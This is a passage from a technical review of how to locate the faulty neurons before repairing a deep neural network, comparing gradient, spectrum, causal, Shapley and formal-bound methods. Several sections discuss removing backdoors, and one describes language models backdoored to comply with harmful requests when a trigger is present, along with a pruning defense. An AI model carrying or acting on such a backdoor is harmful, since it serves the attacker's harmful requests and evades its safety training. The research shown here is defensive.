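Departing from the rule is also weak evidence of a fault. In the image classifiers, the chosen rules covered on average between about 1,000 and 2,500 of the roughly 6,000 training images in a class, and the networks classified most of the others correctly with different neurons on. Repairs based on these rules had modest effects. An attacker had trained one digit classifier to misread images with a small white square. Its accuracy on these images was 10.4%, and the inner-layer repair raised this by 1.8 percentage points.

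### Measuring how much a neuron's output differs

*Repairing Deep Neural Networks Based on Behavior Imitation* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses the size of each neuron's output instead of only whether the neuron is on. Its method, BIRDNN, compares the neuron's output on every failing input with its output on every passing input and adds up the differences. A faster version adds up the outputs for each group first and then takes a single difference.

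```
pairwise score = Σ |output on failing input − output on passing input|, over all pairs
fast score     = |Σ outputs on failing inputs − Σ outputs on passing inputs|
```

The two versions can rank neurons differently. Suppose one neuron outputs 0 and 2 on two failing inputs, and also 0 and 2 on two passing inputs. Its fast score is 0 because it behaves the same in both groups, but its pairwise score is 4. A second neuron outputs 1 on both failing inputs and 0.5 on both passing ones. It distinguishes the groups and has a fast score of 1, but its pairwise score is only 2. The pairwise version therefore gives higher scores to neurons whose output varies a lot, even if the variation has nothing to do with failure.

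A different weakness of the fast version is that its scores depend on how many inputs are in each group, because it uses sums instead of averages. In the small network, with one failing and two passing inputs, both neurons get a score of 1. Averages would give 0 for h1 and 1 for h2, correctly identifying h2 as the neuron that pushes F towards the wrong answer. The problem disappears when the groups are the same size, and Liang and colleagues sampled 10,000 inputs for each.

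On three of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, BIRDNN selected ten neurons in less than a tenth of a second, while the causality-based method of Sun and colleagues took 36 to 41 seconds. Changing the weights of the selected neurons corrected the networks' outputs for all the failing test inputs without making any of the passing ones fail.

However, Liang and colleagues also restricted BIRDNN to neurons from one layer at a time. In the network they tested, this corrected at least 99.96% of the failing inputs, whichever of the six layers they used. If changing a few neurons in any layer is enough, a successful repair is weak evidence that the selected neurons caused the failure.

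### Comparing two versions of a network

Failing inputs usually differ from passing inputs in ways other than the failure itself. They may be darker or contain rarer objects, and a neuron may respond to that difference. Comparing the network with its earlier versions also shows when it began to fail on a particular input.

Tokui, Tokumoto and colleagues (2022), in *NEURECOVER*, use snapshots of the weights saved during training. They compared the final network with the one from an epoch earlier (an epoch is one pass through the training data). Regressed inputs are those that the earlier network classified correctly and the final one does not. Improved inputs are the reverse. Their method, NeuRecover, looks for weights that meet three conditions:

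- they rank high on both gradient and forward impact for regressed inputs
- they are among the weights that changed most between the snapshots
- they do not rank high on both gradient and forward impact for improved inputs

Suppose that w1, w2 and w3 strongly affect regressed inputs. If only w1 and w2 changed a lot, and w2 also strongly affects improved inputs, NeuRecover selects w1.

Tokui and colleagues tested these conditions on nine combinations of network and image collection. Dropping the condition about improved inputs raised the break rate in seven of the nine, so the condition seems to protect correct answers. But the repair rate rose in the same seven. In one clothing classifier, for instance, the break rate rose from 1.5% to 5.3% and the repair rate from 7.5% to 14.1%. The evidence for the condition about changed weights is less clear, since dropping it raised the break rate in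 five cases and lowered it in four.

NeuRecover broke far fewer correct answers than Arachne in most tests, but localization explains only part of this. Tokui and colleagues also changed how the search scores candidate weights. When they restored Arachne's scoring and kept their own localization, the break rate of the same clothing classifier rose from 1.5% to 20.1%. Even with both changes, the repair lowered overall accuracy in seven of the nine networks, though often only slightly. The method also needs snapshots, which someone repairing a downloaded network may not have, and comparing snapshots gives no information about failing inputs that the earlier snapshot also got wrong.

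The more recent *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization* compares a faulty network with a clean version of it. This method can be used against backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a network assign any input to a class chosen by an attacker. It runs the same input through both networks and looks for the layers and neurons whose activations differ most. Any difference must come from the networks' weights, since the input is the same. But the method requires a clean version of the network, and anyone who has one may be able to use it instead of repairing the faulty one.

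### Paths instead of single neurons

Scores for single neurons ignore how an error in one neuron affects the neurons after it. *Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks* therefore looks for suspicious paths through the network. Its method, NP-SBFL, begins with layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the score of the class the network chose among the neurons of the previous layer in proportion to their contributions. Each neuron's share is its relevance, which is divided in the same way among the neurons of the layer before, and so on back to the input. The critical neurons in a layer are the smallest group whose combined relevance exceeds a set fraction of the class score, 0.7 in the experiments. NP-SBFL then computes Tarantula, Ochiai or a similar score for these neurons.

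In the small network, this step corrects the misleading ranking from simple counting. At F the network predicts class B, whose score is −m = 1. h2 contributes 3 to this score and h1 contributes −2, so only h2 is critical. The critical neuron is h1 at P and h2 at Q. If a neuron counts as active only where it is critical, Tarantula gives h2 a score of 0.67 and h1 a score of 0, so h2, which pushes F towards the wrong answer, now ranks first.

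NP-SBFL forms a path by joining the most suspicious neurons in each layer, without scoring the connections between them. Like DeepFault's, its experiments then altered correctly classified images to activate these neurons, but they raised the neurons' outputs one layer after another. In a network for colour photographs, with 50 suspicious neurons and the Ochiai score, accuracy on the altered images fell to 15.0%, compared with 99.6% using DeepFault.

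These results do not isolate the benefit of using paths, because the method of altering the images changed too. *Path Analysis* also reports a fault detection rate, based on altered images that activate suspicious neurons and cause misclassifications. The rate was 96.75% for NP-SBFL and 89.90% for DeepFault, but only 60.61% for a version of NP-SBFL that raised all the neurons' outputs at once. Much of the advantage therefore seems to come from raising the outputs layer by layer.

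The size of the effect also varies between studies. DeepFault reduced a digit classifier's accuracy to 23% in the original experiments but only to 56.5% in *Path Analysis*, although both used the same architecture, ten suspicious neurons and the Tarantula score. Different activation functions may explain some of this gap.

### Active during failures without causing them

All these methods assume that a neuron that behaves differently on failing inputs is connected to the failure, but the connection may be indirect. Suppose a network misclassifies dark photographs because its first layer loses faint edges, and a neuron in a later layer detects darkness. That neuron is active on nearly every failure and few successes, so it gets a high score, but switching it off would not restore the lost edges.

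Research on language models has tested this assumption on hallucinations, which are fluent but false answers. *H-Neurons* (2025) describes a small set of neurons whose activity indicates that a model is hallucinating. A sparse linear classifier, which ignores most neurons, finds them by comparing correct with hallucinated answers. Such neurons may not cause hallucinations, so *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (2026) suppresses and amplifies neurons associated with invented references, and adds a control condition to rule out the general effect of disturbing neurons.

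Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, looked for hallucination neurons in five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They measured how well a classifier predicted hallucinations using AUROC, the probability that it scores a hallucinated answer higher than a correct one (0.5 is chance). The average AUROC was 0.783 on the same kind of question the classifier had learned from, such as law or science. But setting the selected neurons' outputs to zero in three of the models changed the hallucination rate by only 0.2 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Tripling the outputs also had almost no effect.

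The association between activity and wrong answers also depended on the subject. When Vaddi and Vaddi applied a classifier to a different kind of question from the one it was trained on, the average AUROC fell to 0.563, where 0.5 is chance. In one model, a classifier trained on computer code scored 0.21 on moral questions, which means that the activity associated with wrong answers about code tended to accompany right answers about morality. A localization score computed from one set of failures could therefore select neurons associated with correct behaviour on other subjects.

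*Readable but Not Controllable* (Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results for medical questions. Its classifiers detected hallucinations with an AUROC between 0.77 and 0.86, but with about 300 neurons, random ones worked as well as the top-ranked ones. Changing specially selected neurons moved the models' output by 0.012 on the paper's scale, compared with 0.008 for random neurons, a difference that could be due to chance. None of the 16 combinations of model and question set showed a significant benefit from targeting the selected neurons, although several had too few hallucinations for a reliable test. Vankadaru and colleagues conclude that the signal is spread over many neurons with overlapping information.

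Neurons chosen by comparing failures with successes can still influence a network's answers, but switching them off can make those answers worse. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) reports that suppressing seven to nine such neurons significantly lowered the accuracy of both models tested, while suppressing random neurons in the same layers did not significantly change it. Similarly, both spectrum formulas rank neuron h1 in the small network as the most suspicious, but setting it to zero lowers the margin at F from −1 to −3, further from the correct answer.

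## Does intervening on a neuron reveal causes that gradients miss?

The hallucination studies in the previous section chose neurons by their association with failure, then changed the neurons' outputs to see whether the failures stopped. Causal localization uses such experiments to choose the neurons. It sets a neuron's output to a fixed value, runs the rest of the network as usual, and scores the neuron by the effect.

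In the small network, where m = 2·h1 − h2, the gradient ranking puts h1 (gradient 2) ahead of h2 (gradient −1) at the failing input F. Intervening on the neurons reverses this ranking, because setting h2 to 0 repairs the failure while setting h1 to 0 makes it worse.

| Intervention | m at F (should be A) | m at P (should be A) | m at Q (should be B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | 2 | −2 |
| h1 set to 0 | −3 | −2 | −2 |
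| h2 set to 0 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| h2 set to 1 | 1 | 3 | −1 |

Setting h2 to 0 produces a tie on Q, so the network no longer gets Q right. Setting h2 to 1 corrects F and keeps both P and Q correct. No fixed value of h1 can do this, because F is correct only when h1 is above 1.5 and Q only when h1 is below 1. Changing a weight that enters h1 can still repair F, as the first section showed, because the effect of a weight varies with the input.

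### A network as a causal model

A structural causal model is a set of variables, most with a function that computes the variable from its direct causes. The other variables have causes outside the model, which gives only a probability distribution for them. In the small network, x1 and x2 come from outside, and the equations for h1, h2 and m are the functions. The operation do(h2 = 0) replaces the equation for h2 with h2 = 0 and leaves the other equations unchanged.

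Setting a variable can give a different result from observing it. Sun and colleagues, whose method CARE introduced causal localization to network repair in 2022, illustrate this with an example in which a patient's age affects both whether the patient takes a drug and how quickly the patient recovers. Comparing patients who took the drug with those who did not then mixes the effect of the drug with the effect of age. Giving the drug regardless of age separates the two effects.

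The same thing happens with neurons. Among F, P and Q, h1 equals 1 only at F, so whenever we observe h1 = 1, the margin is −1. Setting h1 to 1 on all three inputs gives margins of −1, 0 and 0, because h2 keeps its own value on each input. Intervening would also correctly give a low score to the darkness-detecting neuron from the previous section.

Mueller (2024) points out in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that a neural network is a complete causal graph, since its connections fully determine how an input becomes an output. Anyone with the weights can carry out any intervention exactly. It is harder to choose which interventions to make and to work out what their results mean for repair.

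### How CARE scores a neuron

In medicine, the average causal effect of a treatment is the expected outcome with the treatment minus the expected outcome without it. A neuron's output is a continuous number, so it has no natural "with" and "without". Sun and colleagues therefore hold the neuron x at a value β and define its causal attribution as

```
attribution of x = E[ y | do(x = β) ]
```

where y measures the behaviour they want to repair. To estimate the expectation, CARE samples inputs, runs the network on each with x held at β, and averages y. The measure y depends on the requirement:

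- For fairness, CARE uses pairs of inputs that differ only in a sensitive feature such as gender, and y is the difference between the network's two scores for the favourable class.
- For backdoors, y is the score of the class that the attacker chose. The inputs can be clean or contain the trigger.
- For safety, y is the score of the class that the network ought to choose.

CARE repeats this for every hidden neuron, so the computation grows in proportion to the number of neurons. It then selects the 10% with the highest attribution.

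Sun and colleagues follow a 139-neuron network through the whole process. It predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The probability of a favourable prediction differed by 1.3 percentage points between men and women, above their deliberately strict limit of 1 point. CARE used 12,400 samples to score all the neurons, which took 120 seconds. A few neurons stood out, including the eleventh in the third hidden layer and the third in the fifth. CARE then selected the 13 highest-scoring neurons for repair, and the search that followed reduced the difference to 0.7 points.

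The 10% cut limits the size of the search. It would select 13 of the 139 neurons even if they all had nearly the same score, so being selected is weak evidence that a neuron is responsible. When Sun and colleagues used CARE to repair image classifiers, they scored only the dense layers near the output, so they could not have located a fault in the earlier convolutional layers, which detect local features such as edges and textures.

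### The direction of the score and the value of β

A neuron can have a high attribution without contributing to the problem. Suppose x1 records a person's gender, so Q = (0, 1) and F = (1, 1) describe two people who differ only in gender. Their margins are −2 and −1, a gap of 1. Holding h1 constant leaves the gap at 1, but holding h2 constant widens it to 2, because changes in h2 normally offset half the effect of changes in h1. As written, CARE's formula therefore ranks h2 first, although h2 was making the network fairer.

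A repair through h2 can still work, since raising the weight from x1 to h2 from 1 to 2 closes the gap completely. But the high attribution score then marks h2 as useful for the repair, not as the source of the unfairness. For safety properties, the measure is defined in terms of usefulness, because y is the score of the right answer and neurons that can help produce that answer get a high attribution.

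*Information-Theoretic Testing and Debugging of Fairness Defects in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) presents DICE, a tool that switches neurons on and off and lists helpful neurons, which reduce discrimination, separately from harmful ones, which increase it. The paper reports average effects of 4% to 55% for the helpful neurons and 0.6% to 18.3% for the harmful ones. Activating helpful neurons reduced discrimination by between 5% and 64.3%, with accuracy losses of 2% to 3% at those two extremes.

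The ranking also depends on β, which CARE's definition does not specify. The table shows the average margin over F and P, which both belong in class A, when one neuron is held at β.

| β | h1 held at β | h2 held at β |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.5 | 3 |
| 1 | −0.5 | 2 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 0 |

If y is the score of the right class, CARE would choose h2 when β is 0 or 1 and h1 when β is 2 or 3. All eight numbers are correct causal effects, but of different interventions. Neurons in a real network also have different normal ranges, so a β that is ordinary for one neuron may be extreme for another.

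### Shapley values and SHARPEN

Testing neurons one at a time can miss those that do the same job. Suppose two neurons, a and b, both output 1, and a later part of the network computes min(1, a + b). Setting either neuron to 0 leaves the result at 1 because the other neuron is still on. The gradients of the result with respect to a and b are also zero.

Shapley values, which come from game theory, handle this case. They divide a payoff among players who produced it together. Imagine the players joining a team one by one in random order. A player's Shapley value is the average amount by which the payoff rises when that player joins. For player i among n players,

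```
φ_i = Σ_S  [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]
```

where S runs over all groups without i, and v(S) is the payoff that group S gets by itself. Here the players are neurons, the payoff is the network's output, and neurons that have not joined keep a reference value such as zero. If a joins before b, it raises the output from 0 to 1. If it joins after b, it adds nothing. Its Shapley value is therefore 1/2, and so is b's.

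Calculating Shapley values exactly requires the network's output for every possible group of neurons. CARE's example network, with 139 neurons, has about 7 × 10⁴¹ groups. Deep SHAP approximates the values in a single backward pass by comparing the current input with a reference. At each activation function, it multiplies by the change in the function's output divided by the change in its input, whereas ordinary backpropagation multiplies by the function's slope at the current input.

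In the two-neuron example, the function min(1, a + b) equals a + b − ReLU(a + b − 1). As a and b go from 0 to 1, the input to this ReLU rises from −1 to 1 and its output rises from 0 to 1. The ratio of output change to input change is 1/2, whereas the slope at the end point is 1. Backpropagation uses the slope, so the gradient for a is 1 − 1 = 0. Deep SHAP uses the ratio, so the contribution of a is 1 − 1/2 = 1/2, which is the correct Shapley value. In deeper networks, Deep SHAP's approximation of Shapley values is not always exact.

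SHARPEN, the method from *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization* that compares a faulty network with a clean one, uses Deep SHAP for the comparison. For the same triggered image, it computes each activation's contribution S in both networks, using a pool of harmless images as the reference. It then scores first the layers, and then the neurons within the most suspicious ones, by

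```
layer score  = average of |S_faulty − S_clean| over the layer's activations
neuron score = |S_faulty − S_clean| for that neuron's activation
```

In a convolutional layer, an activation can be traced to the filter that produced it. *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach* gives the example of an activation that scores 0.85 and comes from filter 128. One weight in the filter is 0.73 and its input is 1.62, so the weight contributes about 1.18 to the activation. If this is among the largest contributions, the weight becomes a candidate for repair.

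In a 16-layer image classifier with a backdoor, the last two fully connected layers scored highest. SHARPEN also selected two convolutional layers with fairly high scores, which CARE would have excluded because it only considers fully connected layers. In a smaller classifier, changing the top-ranked neurons cut a backdoor's success rate by about 99%, while changing random neurons had almost no effect.

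### What the clean reference model contributes

SHARPEN's backdoor example uses the network from before the attack as its clean network. In the experiments, the networks trained normally for 100 epochs and then for 10 more on data that included poisoned images. The two versions therefore have the same architecture and share their first 100 epochs of training, so neuron 50 in one corresponds to neuron 50 in the other. A separately trained clean network would not work, because its neuron 50 could have a different role.

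Comparing the attacked network with the clean version makes localization much easier, because it isolates what changed during the last ten epochs, when the attack is known to have happened. SHARPEN's success in these tests is therefore weak evidence that it would work when only the faulty version is available. Even with the clean version, harmless changes from the extra training also raise scores. The score is also an absolute value, so a neuron that lost its normal role during the attack ranks as high as one that gained a malicious role. One of the channels SHARPEN flagged responded much more weakly in the attacked network than in the clean one.

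For unfairness and adversarial examples (inputs with tiny changes that cause errors), there is no moment of attack and no clean earlier network, so SHARPEN has to contrast failing inputs with harmless ones instead. Shapley values measure contributions more carefully than the simple comparisons in the previous section, but differences between the two groups of inputs can distort them in the same way.

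### INNER's probes

INNER, the method presented in *Interpretability Based Neural Network Repair* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), does not need a clean reference model. It uses model probes to estimate how much each neuron contributes to the undesired behaviour, a procedure the paper calls neuron routing. A probe is usually a simple classifier that predicts some piece of information from a layer's activations. *A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches* (You, Mo and colleagues, 2025) explains that INNER analyses the influential features in hidden layers to find the faulty neurons, then adjusts their weights so that abnormal features match normal ones.

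A probe alone shows only that a layer contains information, which the rest of the network may not use. Repair results are more relevant evidence. Chen and colleagues found that other repair methods also improved when they used the neurons INNER had selected, so the selection seems to be useful even without INNER's own method of changing weights.

### Freezing neurons instead of changing weights

IDNN, another method from 2024, repairs a network with the same intervention it uses to locate neurons. It searches for the smallest set of neurons whose freezing removes the undesired behaviour, then leaves them frozen at fixed outputs without changing any weights. The experiment that selects the neurons therefore also shows what the repaired network will do on the inputs tested. CARE lacks this advantage because it scores a neuron by holding its output constant but repairs the network by changing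 weights, after which the neuron's output still varies.

Freezing h2 at 1 repairs the small network on all three inputs, but the margin becomes 2·h1 − 1, so the network no longer uses x2. On the square where x1 and x2 run from 0 to 1, this reverses the answer for 37.5% of inputs, more than any of the six weight changes in the first section did. Dong and colleagues also replaced neuron outputs with constants, but they used a gate to confine the change to regions where the network had failed.

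Removing a neuron does more harm when it serves both the faulty and the correct behaviour. *Walling up Backdoors in Intrusion Detection Systems* (2019) tried to remove a backdoor from a network that detects attacks on computer systems by pruning the neurons least active on normal data. The backdoor remained, and pruning too many neurons reduced accuracy. The paper then measured how closely each neuron's activity correlated with the trigger. If the backdoor had its own neurons, their correlations would have been near 1 and the others near 0. Many values lay in between, which suggests that most neurons served both purposes.

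*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) isolates neurons in language models with a backdoor that makes them comply with harmful requests containing a trigger. Before the repair, triggered requests produced activations like those of harmless requests. Afterwards, their activations moved away from the harmless ones from the middle layers onward, and in the last layers they approached those of ordinary harmful requests, which the model refuses. The activations changed across the layers differently than in the original refusals, so the repair restored the behaviour without restoring the original computation.

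### Are gradients only correlations?

Sun and colleagues justify causal scores by saying that gradient methods draw on "statistical correlations", whereas repair requires finding the neurons that cause the defect. In a short review of the field, *Causality-Driven Neural Network Repair*, Vares and Johnson (2025) similarly argue that conventional methods such as fine-tuning and pruning rely on correlations and therefore often produce repairs that do not generalize.

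The criticism fits methods that count how often neurons are active, but it does not fit gradients. A gradient is the effect of a very small intervention:

```
∂m/∂h = limit, as ε goes to 0, of  [ m with do(h = h₀ + ε)  −  m ] / ε
```

where h₀ is the neuron's present output. Sun and colleagues themselves describe the gradient method as measuring how much perturbing a neuron affects the output, which is a causal question. Both kinds of score are causal, and they differ in the size of the intervention.

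At F, gradients predict the effects of the larger interventions exactly. Setting h2 to 0 lowers it by 3, and its gradient is −1, so m changes by −1 × −3 = 3, from −1 to 2. Setting h1 to 0 lowers it by 1, and its gradient is 2, so m changes by 2 × −1 = −2, from −1 to −3. The plain gradient ranking put h1 above h2 because it didn't account for how far each neuron was from zero. Multiplying each gradient by that distance corrects the ranking without any intervention.

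Large interventions add information to the gradient when the network is nonlinear between the neuron's present value and β. For example, suppose a later neuron computes ReLU(h2 − 4). At F, where h2 is 3, its gradient with respect to h2 is zero, but setting h2 to 6 makes it output 2. The switching and saturation described in the second section are the main reason to prefer causal scores to gradients. Averaging over many inputs also helps, but gradient scores can be averaged too.

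CARE's repairs were generally better with causal scores than with gradient scores, but this comparison cannot establish whether intervening reveals causes that gradients miss. For fairness, the causal score was based on the difference between the predictions for two people, while the gradient score was based on the favourable output itself. A neuron can have a large effect on everyone's prediction without affecting that difference. A better test would use the gradient of the difference.

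A study by You et al. tested 16 repair methods on five image collections under the same conditions and grouped methods that showed no statistically significant difference. By repair rate, the causal method CARE fell in the same group as Arachne, which uses gradients and forward impact, and below both INNER and the gradient-based I-REPAIR. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of localization, because the methods also change weights differently, and CARE was originally aimed at backdoors, unfairness and safety violations rather than ordinary misclassifications. Still, the results don't suggest that causal scores have a large general advantage.

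The evidence is somewhat more favourable outside repair. *Causal Analysis for Robust Interpretability of Neural Networks* (Ahmad, 2024) reports that causal explanations of image classifiers were more stable and faithful than those from standard attribution methods, and suggests using its graphs of neuron interactions for repair.

### Joint effects and cancelled effects

Redundant neurons like a and b are a problem for any method that intervenes on one neuron at a time. Mueller calls this overdetermination, where several causes are each sufficient for an effect, and argues that such methods will systematically miss these causes. A localization step that tests neurons separately could therefore miss a backdoor that uses two redundant neurons.

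Testing groups of neurons instead quickly becomes impractical. CARE selected 13 neurons from a 139-neuron network, which has more than 10¹⁷ possible groups of that size. Vares and Johnson list the amount of computation required first among the problems of causal repair, saying that complexity grows exponentially with the number of variables. They suggest faster hardware, compression and lighter causal models. Their other concerns are the trade-off between repair and accuracy, for which they recommend optimizing several objectives at once, and the lack of standard benchmarks. These are sensible proposals for making causal repair faster and easier to compare, but they do not show that it finds the right neurons.

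Some methods, such as Adversarial Neuron Pruning, perturb all neurons together. *One-shot Neural Backdoor Erasing via Adversarial Weight Masking* (2022) explains that this method slightly scales each neuron's weights and biases, searches for the combination of changes that exposes the most sensitive neurons, and prunes those neurons. This needs one optimization instead of a test for every group, but because it measures sensitivity to small changes, it may miss neurons that matter only when they switch off completely.

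Another reply is that redundancy also occurs outside neural networks. *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that every account of causes in terms of interventions must deal with overlapping and overdetermined causes, and that researchers can manage the problem with suitable control conditions. This is a good defence of intervening to learn about networks, but it is less help in deciding which of two redundant neurons to change, or whether to change both.

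Effects along different paths can also cancel. If the weight from x1 to h2 were 2 instead of 1, raising x1 by 1 would raise both 2·h1 and h2 by 2, as long as both neurons stayed on, and m would not change. An intervention on x1 would show no effect on m, although x1 affects h1 and h1 affects m. A neuron in an early layer can likewise score zero even though changing just one of its outgoing weights could repair a failure.

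Mueller shows in a language model with 70 million parameters that scoring features by their effect on the final output can hide earlier causes. Earlier work had traced how the model continues a numbered list and found a feature in layer 3 that promotes the next item but had no inputs in the causal graph. Mueller repeated the analysis with that feature's activation as the target and found features for particular numbers in layer 0, sequences of numbers in layer 1, and increasing sequences in layer 2. If such a model failed on lists, a localization method aimed only at the final output might lead someone to repair layer 3 when the mistake began in layer 1.

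### Activations that never occur

When x1 and x2 cannot be negative, as with pixel brightness, h2 = x1 + 2·x2 is never smaller than h1 = x1. Setting h2 to 0 at F while h1 stays at 1 therefore creates a combination that no real input can produce, and the rest of the network was never trained to handle it.

Suppose the next layer also subtracts 4·ReLU(h1 − h2) from the margin. This term is zero for all real inputs, so the network behaves as before on them. But setting h2 to 0 at F makes the term 4 and the margin −2 instead of 2. Now h2 appears not to be to blame, because of a term that never affects a real answer.

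Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, prove that interventions commonly produce activations outside the network's normal set. In their simplest case, the normal activations fill a disc of radius r. Combining the horizontal coordinate of the disc's rightmost point with the vertical coordinate of its topmost point gives a point r√2 from the centre, outside the disc. The same happens for nearly every shape except a box aligned with the axes. They also tested three popular kinds of intervention on real models, and each produced activations that differed from normal ones by more than normal activations differed from one another.

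Such activations are not always misleading. Grant and colleagues call the difference from normal activations harmless if it has no effect on later layers, and pernicious if it activates hidden pathways, like the extra term above, or changes behaviour that the experiment does not measure. In a model with 7 billion parameters, they also trained interventions to stay closer to normal activations without losing accuracy on the task, which they present as a first step.

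A less extreme β can reduce the risk. Mueller notes that researchers generally do not consider setting a neuron to zero a principled choice unless zero is its default value. β can instead be the neuron's average output, or its output on a similar input that the network handles correctly. In the small network, the average of h2 over F, P and Q is about 2.3. Holding h2 there moves the margin at F in the right direction, but only to m = −0.3, so the output is still wrong.

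When a method freezes neurons permanently, unusual activations become the normal activations of the repaired network, so the relevant test is how that network behaves on a wide range of inputs. Holding h2 at 1.9 gives a margin of m = 0.1 at F and appears to repair it, but the margin at the nearby point (0.9, 1) is −0.1. Even an average of causal effects over sampled inputs cannot rule out a failure at an unsampled input. Ma and colleagues class causal localization, along with gradient and activation methods, as a heuristic without theoretical guarantees.

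## Can formal bounds show which neurons to repair?

Suppose the small network must output class A on the whole box where x1 and x2 lie between 0.9 and 1.1. The previous section showed that holding h2 at 1.9 corrects F = (1, 1) but not a nearby point. This repair fails on the quarter of the box where x1 is below 0.95, and ten random samples would probably include a failure. Holding h2 at 1.81 fails on only 2.5% of the box, so ten random samples would miss every failure about 78% of the time.

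Samples can also miss a neuron altogether. For example, the network could have a third hidden neuron, h3 = ReLU(x1 − x2 − 0.15), with 100·h3 subtracted from the margin. Within the box, h3 is on only in a corner near (1.1, 0.9), about 3% of the area, where it lowers the margin by up to 5. If no sample falls in that corner, activation counts, weight gradients and setting h3's output to zero all give h3 a score of zero.

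Ma, Xuan and colleagues (2026) found in *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* that repairs based on samples left many failures. They compared methods on Compas, a dataset used to predict whether defendants will reoffend. For 42 of the 100 people in the repair set, changing only the person's age could change the prediction. This was still true of 17 people after repair with CARE, the causal method from the previous section, and of 16 after repair with GRFT, which trains the network to give similar outputs to sampled pairs of similar people. Some of the remaining failures may involve ages the methods did not sample, and others may be sampled pairs they failed to correct.

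### Interval bounds

Interval bound propagation computes a range for each neuron instead of a single value. It starts with the ranges of the inputs and works through the network one layer at a time. For a neuron with bias b, before its activation function,

```
lower bound = b + Σ (positive weight × lower bound of its input)
                + Σ (negative weight × upper bound of its input)
```

The formula for the upper bound swaps "lower" and "upper" on the right-hand side. ReLU then replaces any negative bound with zero. The bounds are sound, meaning the true value always lies between them.

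On the box, h1 lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and h2 between 2.7 and 3.3. The margin m = 2·h1 − h2 therefore lies between 1.8 − 3.3 = −1.5 and 2.2 − 2.7 = −0.5. This proves that the original network outputs B everywhere in the box. The bounds also reveal the extra neuron h3 without a sample in the right corner. Its input lies between −0.35 and 0.05, so its output is at most 0.05 and lowers the margin by at most 5.

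However, the true range of m is narrower, from −1.3 to −0.7. The bound of −1.5 combines the lowest h1, which needs x1 = 0.9, with the highest h2, which needs x1 = 1.1. Interval bounds treat the two neurons as independent, although both depend on x1.

### Linear relaxation

Linear relaxation keeps track of such dependencies by bounding each neuron with linear functions of earlier neurons. If a ReLU neuron is on throughout the region, or off throughout it, its output is already linear. If its input z can range from a negative number l to a positive number u, two lines enclose its output:

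```
k·z  ≤  ReLU(z)  ≤  u·(z − l) / (u − l),   with k between 0 and 1
```

The method substitutes these lines backwards through the network until only the inputs remain. In the small network, both neurons are on throughout the box, so substitution gives m = x1 − 2·x2 and the exact range.

The fairness paper by Ma and colleagues gives an example where relaxation helps but is not exact. The inputs satisfy 0 ≤ x1 ≤ 8 and −1 ≤ x2 ≤ 1, and the network computes

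```
h1 = ReLU(x1 + 6·x2)
h2 = ReLU(x1 − 6·x2)
y  = 1 − 0.1·h1 − 0.1·h2
```

Both ReLU inputs range from −6 to 14, so interval bounds allow h1 = h2 = 14 and y = −1.8, although no input makes both neurons that large. The upper line for each neuron is 0.7·z + 4.2. Substituting the two lines gives a lower bound of −0.96 on y, whose true minimum is −0.6.

### From bounds to target ranges

Bounds can also be used in reverse, to find how much a neuron's value must change. In the small network, h1 is at least 0.9 on the box, so keeping h2 below 1.8 guarantees class A throughout. To repair the network on the box by changing h1 alone, h1 would have to exceed 1.65, because h2 can reach 3.3.

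These target ranges do not determine which neuron should rank first. h1 would have to rise by 0.75 from its lowest value and h2 would have to fall by 1.5 from its highest, so h1 needs the smaller change. In percentages, however, h1 must rise by 83% and h2 must fall by 45%, so h2 ranks first. A score could instead limit each neuron to values it takes on ordinary inputs. If inputs normally lie between 0 and 1.1, h1 never exceeds 1.1 on them. Holding h1 at 1.1 guarantees only that m is at least −1.1, whereas holding h2 at 0 guarantees that m is at least 1.8.

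Passing inputs can narrow a target range. At Q = (0, 1), h1 is 0 and the correct class is B, so h2 must stay above 0. A constant value of h2 between 0 and 1.8 therefore works for both the box and Q. This range includes 1, the value that repaired the network in the previous section, but excludes 1.9.

Keeping a neuron within such a target range is sufficient but not necessary. Lowering the x2-to-h2 weight from 2 to 0.8 also gives class A throughout the box, although h2 reaches 1.98 at (1.1, 1.1). The margin stays positive because h1 is also higher there. Keeping h2 below 1.8 would require lowering the weight to below about 0.64.

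### VeRe

Ma, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *VeRe*, brought linear relaxation into fault localization. Their concern was that methods based on gradients or causal analysis depend heavily on the quality of the available failing data and on rules of thumb for choosing layers or neurons. Their method, VeRe, has two stages:

1. It uses linear relaxation to calculate a "repair significance" for each neuron symbolically, and identifies the problematic neurons.
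2. It optimizes the parameters of those neurons to correct the network's behaviour.

Symbolic calculation may have an advantage over CARE because it can treat a neuron's output as a variable and compute a bound that covers a range of values. CARE holds the neuron at a single value β, and its ranking can change with that value. But someone still has to choose the range for the symbolic bound, and the small network shows that this choice can also affect the ranking.

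Ma and colleagues tested VeRe on backdoors and safety properties. On average, it reduced the success rate of backdoor attacks from 98.47% to 0.38%, with a 0.9% drop in the network's performance. It also repaired all 36 safety tasks. Its average generalization on those tasks was 99.87%, which means some inputs outside the repair data must still have violated the requirement. These results reflect localization and optimization together, so they do not show how much of the success came from the bounds.

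The main benefit claimed for VeRe is better localization when failing data are scarce. In their 2025 paper on a later method, ProRepair, Ma and colleagues say that VeRe locates faults more precisely in this situation but still needs additional clean data. They also say that it does not guarantee a successful repair and cannot handle continuous regions. VeRe uses formal bounds to choose neurons, but this does not prove that the repaired network is correct. The VeRe and ProRepair papers share a first author, so the praise for VeRe's precision is not independent.

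### ProF changes every layer

ProF, the method from *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks*, also uses bounds, but it does not select neurons. It repairs individual unfairness, where changing only a sensitive feature such as age or gender changes a person's prediction. For each person in the repair set, it considers every similar person at once. The repair has two stages:

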